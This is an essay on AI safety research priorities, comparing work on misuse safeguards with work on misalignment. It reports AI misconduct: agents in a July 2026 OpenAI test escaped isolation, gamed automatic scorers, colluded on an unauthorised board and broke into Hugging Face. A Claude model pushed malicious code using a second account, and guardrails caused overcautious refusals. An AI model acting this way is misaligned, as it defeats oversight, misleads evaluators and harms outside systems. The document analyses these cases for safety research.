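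The answer depends partly on governance, where Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think efforts to reduce the two risks conflict less often. Outside assessments before release, clear liability for harm and less pressure to race against competitors could each reduce both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want developers' safety tests to cover misuse by the designers themselves, which tests aimed at ordinary users would miss.

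## Should researchers who work on misalignment move to misuse safeguards?

Monitoring and robustness research can help with both misuse and misalignment, but many other misuse safeguards do little against a misaligned model. A researcher who moves to misuse will therefore usually give up some progress on misalignment. Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt debated whether this tradeoff is worthwhile in the exchange where they disagreed about the cost of human review.

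### How much of the field should work on robustness?

O'Gara wanted more work on robustness against inputs designed to fool models and monitors. He assumed that the most dangerous abilities would appear first in hosted models and that people who would misuse those models would be able to access them.

O'Gara also doubted that the problem would be solved soon. Researchers had published thousands of papers on robustness in the previous decade, but Nicholas Carlini, a leading expert, had estimated that 90% of published defences were roughly useless. The most robust models still failed on 3 out of 10 pictures under a limited attack, even on the simple task of sorting small pictures into ten categories. O'Gara saw the slow progress as a reason to put more people on the problem. It could also be a reason to work on something else, since another year of research may achieve little if most defences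 fail.

He thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by safety-focused researchers, and he didn't claim it was the best choice for any particular person. He expected the field to grow to 10,000 people later in the decade, and worried that the few topics it concentrated on, mainly interpretability and supervising very capable AI systems, couldn't absorb so many newcomers. A field that large might reasonably include a topic that a group of a dozen researchers should skip.

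Greenblatt agreed that AI companies should manage catastrophic misuse, but thought most people could do more good by preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. He was discussing only the misuse of hosted models, and thought protecting model weights from theft was very useful. He considered four ways misusing a hosted model might do serious harm.

| Threat | Why Greenblatt was less worried |
|---|---|
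| Cybercrime | Enormous damage would take a huge number of requests, so society would notice first |
| Mass persuasion | It would probably also take a huge number of requests |
| Biological terrorism | Terrorists would still face practical obstacles, and developers could leave biology out of the training data |
| Unauthorised AI research | Companies could detect heavy use by checking random samples of traffic |

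He expected governments to find it politically feasible to restrict access to powerful models once society noticed large-scale attacks. He was less sure about biology, and acknowledged that many people who knew more than he did considered the risk large, partly because of information they thought too dangerous to share.

O'Gara replied that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about misaligned AI suddenly causing extinction. Greenblatt agreed up to a point. A terrorist who uses a chatbot has to know what to ask and solve whatever problems the chatbot can't. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could do the planning itself and train human helpers over many months. It would also be harder to stop, because a company can close a terrorist's account but may not be able to find every copy of an escaped system. This is a good reason to treat the two risks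 differently, though it applies only to systems capable enough to escape and keep running.

The two also drew different conclusions from companies' interest in the problem. O'Gara suggested that outside researchers should perhaps work on monitoring because AI companies need to solve it. Greenblatt observed that serious misuse would threaten the companies' commercial success, which gives them a reason to pay for the work themselves.

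Another argument in the thread was that misuse research could lead to regulation by showing that models are dangerous. Greenblatt thought tests of dangerous abilities would help with this, but building countermeasures wouldn't particularly.

### Which assumptions have held up?

O'Gara was right that the strongest abilities would reach hosted models first, but open-weight models have lagged by less than a year. The attackers that Britain's cyber security centre described in November 2026 used open-weight models as well as resold access to hosted ones, so perfectly robust hosted models would have stopped only some of the attackers.

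He seems to have been too pessimistic about defending against human attackers, since red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's latest classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. He was more accurate about automated attacks, which got past the classifiers on nearly all of a small set of harmful biology prompts.

So far, the field has grown much less than O'Gara expected. His limit of 5% to 10% would be 30 to 60 people if about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, or 60 to 120 people using the higher estimate of 1,200. More than 100 people were already working on safeguards that run while a model is in use. These figures count people rather than research, and some of the 100 or more work on things other than robustness. Even so, someone who accepted O'Gara's limit could reasonably conclude that the field has reached it.

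Greenblatt expected governments and companies to restrict access, and this has proved fairly accurate. In 2026, without waiting for a catastrophe, OpenAI at first limited its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, and the US Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models for a time. But restrictions on hosted models give attackers a reason to switch to open-weight models, which Greenblatt had set aside.

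He now seems to have expected too much from account bans, because one operator that Anthropic banned was back within days. He was right that developers could filter biology out of training data, at least for small models, but a filtered model can still use papers supplied in a prompt.

Greenblatt's doubts about biological terrorism are harder to judge. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and the risk teams at government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. They have access to strong models and sensitive evidence, so their view should carry some weight. But they are judging an attack that hasn't happened, so they can't show that he was wrong about the practical obstacles.

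When a company tries hard, misuse of its hosted models looks about as manageable as he thought. Misuse is harder to manage in the areas he excluded, such as open-weight models, and at companies that don't try.

### The debate under a job advertisement

A similar debate took place in 2025 in the comments on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the recruitment notice for people to build classifiers and probes. One commenter thought most people who could do the job could do something even better, such as reducing misalignment risk. The commenter argued that misuse posed less risk and that companies were closer to solving it for hosted models. The commenter added that safeguards at Anthropic would do nothing about stolen models or about open-weight models, which the commenter put 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

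The same commenter added that most misuse of hosted models would involve other companies' models, and that Anthropic's safeguards probably wouldn't spread to those companies. Research on misalignment might improve safety at several companies.

Someone who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic replied that Anthropic's safeguards could encourage competitors to improve theirs. This person said Anthropic's actions had "meaningfully influenced" them when they worked at Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic planned to keep publishing its safeguards research.

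Anthropic published the design of its cheaper classifier system in 2026, so other developers can copy it. The first commenter's claim about spreading therefore seems too strong for new methods, but it is more convincing for the daily work of running a safeguard. An engineer who adjusts the threshold on Claude's biology classifier or investigates a suspicious account mainly protects Anthropic's own service.

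Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards is that they help against misalignment, through shared methods and any effect on policy. This work could be comparably useful to joining Anthropic's alignment science team, the commenter thought, especially for someone who deliberately chose projects that help with both problems. But the commenter still thought people mainly worried about misalignment should prefer the alignment team by default, unless they had a strong comparative advantage or a particularly exciting project elsewhere. This default seems sensible, because a team responsible for stopping weapons requests will have to put that work first when it is busy.

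How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones determines how long a hosted safeguard is useful. In discussing what would happen if the leading companies paused, Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's Safeguards team, has argued that open-weight developers keep up largely by distillation, training their models on the outputs of leading ones. If he is right, account monitoring that detects large-scale copying could lengthen the lag, so some work at one company would also delay misuse elsewhere.

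### Adding an engineer to the example

In the invented example of comparative advantage, a researcher could make 10 units of progress on misalignment or 8 on reducing misuse in a year. A security analyst couldn't build classifiers, but a machine learning engineer who detects fraud for a bank could. Suppose this engineer could make 1 unit of progress on misalignment or 7 on reducing misuse in a year.

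| | Misalignment progress in a year | Safeguards built in a year | Misalignment progress given up per unit of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 10 units | 8 units | 1.25 units |
| Machine learning engineer | 1 unit | 7 units | 0.14 units |
| Security analyst | 1 unit | 0 units | Can't build them |

The researcher is better than the engineer at both jobs, but gives up nearly nine times as much misalignment progress for each unit of safeguards built. If the engineer builds safeguards and the researcher studies misalignment, they produce 7 units of safeguards and 10 of misalignment progress. If they swap jobs, they produce one more unit of safeguards but nine fewer of misalignment progress.

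Suppose a company has one vacancy and will hire the engineer unless a researcher takes the job. The researcher would build 8 units of safeguards and the engineer would build 7, so hiring the researcher adds only 1 unit. If the engineer then goes back to the bank, the researcher has given up 10 units of misalignment progress for that 1 unit of safeguards.

The objection that police and security agencies can't build these safeguards is therefore a good reason to recruit engineers, but only sometimes a reason for alignment researchers to move. One such case is when engineers aren't available, which may happen because a government institute can't match what they earn elsewhere or a company needs someone within weeks. An alignment researcher should then build the safeguards if one unit of safeguards is worth more than 1.25 units of misalignment progress, as in the original example.

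Another exception is work that requires research experience with language models. Suppose the task is to invent a way of making safeguards on open-weight models hard to remove, and the engineer could produce only half a unit in a year. For each unit, the engineer would give up 2 units of misalignment progress and the researcher would give up 1.25 (assuming the researcher is as productive on this task as on classifiers), so the researcher would have the comparative advantage in safeguards.

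Even if plenty of engineers already work on misuse safeguards, a misalignment researcher should join them if the safeguards are valuable enough. But each engineer who joins probably takes on one of the most useful remaining tasks, leaving less valuable work for the next person.

### What one more person adds

As a simple model of these diminishing returns, suppose that *n* people working on a problem produce value *v* × ln(*n*), where *v* is the problem's importance and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 100 people to 200 then adds as much value as going from 200 to 400. One more person adds about *v*/*n*, so another worker can add less to a more important problem if enough people already work on it.

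Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people work on misalignment and 100 on misuse, and that the value of adding one person to a problem is proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number of people working on it. Moving one person from misalignment to misuse then does more good as long as misalignment is less than 5 times as important as misuse.

Two further quantities affect the answer. Transfer, *t*, is the misalignment progress that someone working on misuse still makes, as a share of what they would have made by working on misalignment directly. Reach, *r*, is the share of misuse risk that the safeguard can affect. Moving is worthwhile if

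*r* × *v*ₘ/100 + *t* × *v*ₐ/500 > *v*ₐ/500,

which simplifies to

*v*ₐ/*v*ₘ < 5*r* / (1 − *t*).

| Misuse risk the work can reach | Transfer to misalignment | Moving pays if misalignment is less than |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | None | 5 times as important |
| All of it | One half | 10 times as important |
| One fifth | One half | 2 times as important |
| One fifth | None | Equally important |

Someone who thinks misalignment is three times as important as misuse should move in the first two cases and stay in the other two. Disagreements about priorities may therefore be more about what a particular safeguard can achieve than about which problem is worse.

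A safeguard on one company's hosted models may realistically have a reach of one fifth, because it doesn't cover open-weight models, stolen weights, other companies' products, or misuse by chief executives or governments that control the model. A low figure for reach makes sense for anyone who thinks those executives and governments pose most of the danger.

Transfer could even be negative. In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that"*, simeon_c (2026) argues that very strong misuse guardrails can cause misaligned behaviour. On this view, a model trained to withstand persistent and sophisticated manipulation becomes "paranoid" about anything remotely related to the forbidden subject. simeon_c blames such guardrails for an incident that month in which an AI system in effect told the writer's co-founder that it couldn't do as he asked. This is one interpretation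 of a single incident, but it is consistent with the more ordinary finding that some safeguards make models refuse harmless requests. If each person working on misuse set misalignment research back by a quarter of what they could have added to it, the threshold in the first row would fall from 5 to 4.

The formula also assumes that each person is equally productive at both jobs. In the three-person example, the researcher is 0.8 times as productive on safeguards as on misalignment, and the engineer is 7 times as productive. With a reach of one fifth and no transfer, these ratios are also their thresholds, so if misalignment is three times as important as misuse, only the engineer should build safeguards.

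The model leaves out several things that could reverse its advice:

- **Difficulty.** It assumes that both problems respond to extra work in the same way. If most new defences against tampering fail, adding people may achieve much less than the formula predicts.
- **Other people's decisions.** If 50 people read the same argument and all move, the field will have 450 people on misalignment and 150 on misuse, and the basic threshold will fall from 5 to 3.
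- **Hiring.** If a company would have filled the job anyway, the number of people working on misuse doesn't rise when a researcher takes it.
- **Timing.** In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026, Greenblatt gives a median estimate of about 2031 for when AI will fully automate AI research. Anyone who agrees should favour work that will be useful before then and discount projects that would take a decade.

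### The break-in at Hugging Face

When O'Gara and Greenblatt debated, the danger from misaligned AI was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another got online, shared what they had learned and broke into both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, all without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

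Greenblatt investigated the incident as an outsider, together with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board within a week to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They tried to make their cheating look legitimate, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

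The incident is a reason to give misalignment more weight, particularly for people who had doubted that it would soon harm anyone outside an AI company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In the August interview, Greenblatt said he had expected bad behaviour to become rarer but more severe. He had been roughly right until recently, when it became more common than he expected. One case that surprised him occurred in a UK AI Security Institute test, where a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used a second account to argue for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

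His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that Anthropic's own audits had found less misaligned behaviour overall as reward-based training increased. Greenblatt accepted this as some evidence of improvement but suspected that models often know when they are being tested. He also worried that if companies punish the cheating they detect, models may learn to hide it better. Patel thought they might learn not to cheat, as most children do. There is no decisive evidence for either view, which is a reason for more misalignment research.

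But OpenAI's account suggests that ordinary safeguards could have prevented much of the harm. The company had not applied many of the protections it uses for customers, such as safety classifiers and automatic reviews of agents' actions. In a later test, the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

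These are OpenAI's own findings, made with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not assess the company's safeguards. The findings are still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how significant this was. Better detection research would not have fixed that failure, because OpenAI needed to switch on the monitors it already had and make sure warnings reached someone with the authority to stop the test.

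In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and observe that the safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. OpenAI's response includes both security and alignment work. It is building stronger barriers around its test systems, which security engineers can do, and training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The alignment work was needed because 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Monitoring can catch an agent that won't give up on such a task, but it doesn't explain why training produced that agent.

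The incident also weakens one reason for thinking misalignment is neglected. OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned run of reward-based training on hold. Misbehaviour this visible loses a company money and harms its reputation, much as misuse does, so companies will probably pay to reduce it. They have less reason to look for hidden aims in their models that haven't yet caused trouble.

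Before the incident, Buck Shlegeris argued in *Buck's Shortform* that most of the risk from early scheming AI (AI that secretly works against its developers) comes from models that companies use internally to develop more AI. These models need access to computing power and model weights, and companies would find it very expensive to do without the models. OpenAI's agents weren't scheming, but they were also working inside the company. Someone who joins a team that protects a public chatbot may therefore build useful tools but never apply them where misaligned AI could do the most damage.

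### Which researchers should move?

The objection to leaving misuse to other institutions applies most clearly to engineers who don't work on misalignment, since their moving to misuse safeguards would slow misalignment research very little. Companies should recruit these engineers where they already work, not mainly on forums that safety researchers read.

The case for working on misuse safeguards also applies to people who want to work on misalignment but can't find a job in it. They might otherwise spend a year applying for jobs, so they would give up little by switching, even if they are talented. O'Gara's concern that a few research topics can't absorb everyone is most persuasive for this group.

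The decision is closer for researchers who study monitoring, AI control or robustness. They lose little by moving if the new job lets them test their methods on AI agents as well as on users, and if the employer will let them publish. A job running a mature classifier for one company's chatbot is less attractive, since an engineer could probably do it almost as well. These researchers might do more good by extending monitoring to the internal tests and training runs where OpenAI lacked it.

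A few alignment researchers should consider working on open-weight safeguards, especially researchers who know how pretraining shapes a model. Developers have little commercial reason to fund this work, and general engineers may lack the research experience for it. But researchers who move should have a specific idea that could survive attacks by other people, because many earlier defences didn't. They should also test it on more than one size of model. Orr warns, in a discussion of other research, that many results from small models don't carry over to large ones.

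The objection gives alignment researchers little reason to move if they study why training produces cheating or how to find aims that a model conceals. METR wants independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious incidents and trace the models' motives to how companies trained and used the models. A fraud engineer can't easily do this work, and alignment researchers have more real behaviour to study after July 2026. The objection also doesn't give them a reason to retrain in biology for DNA screening.
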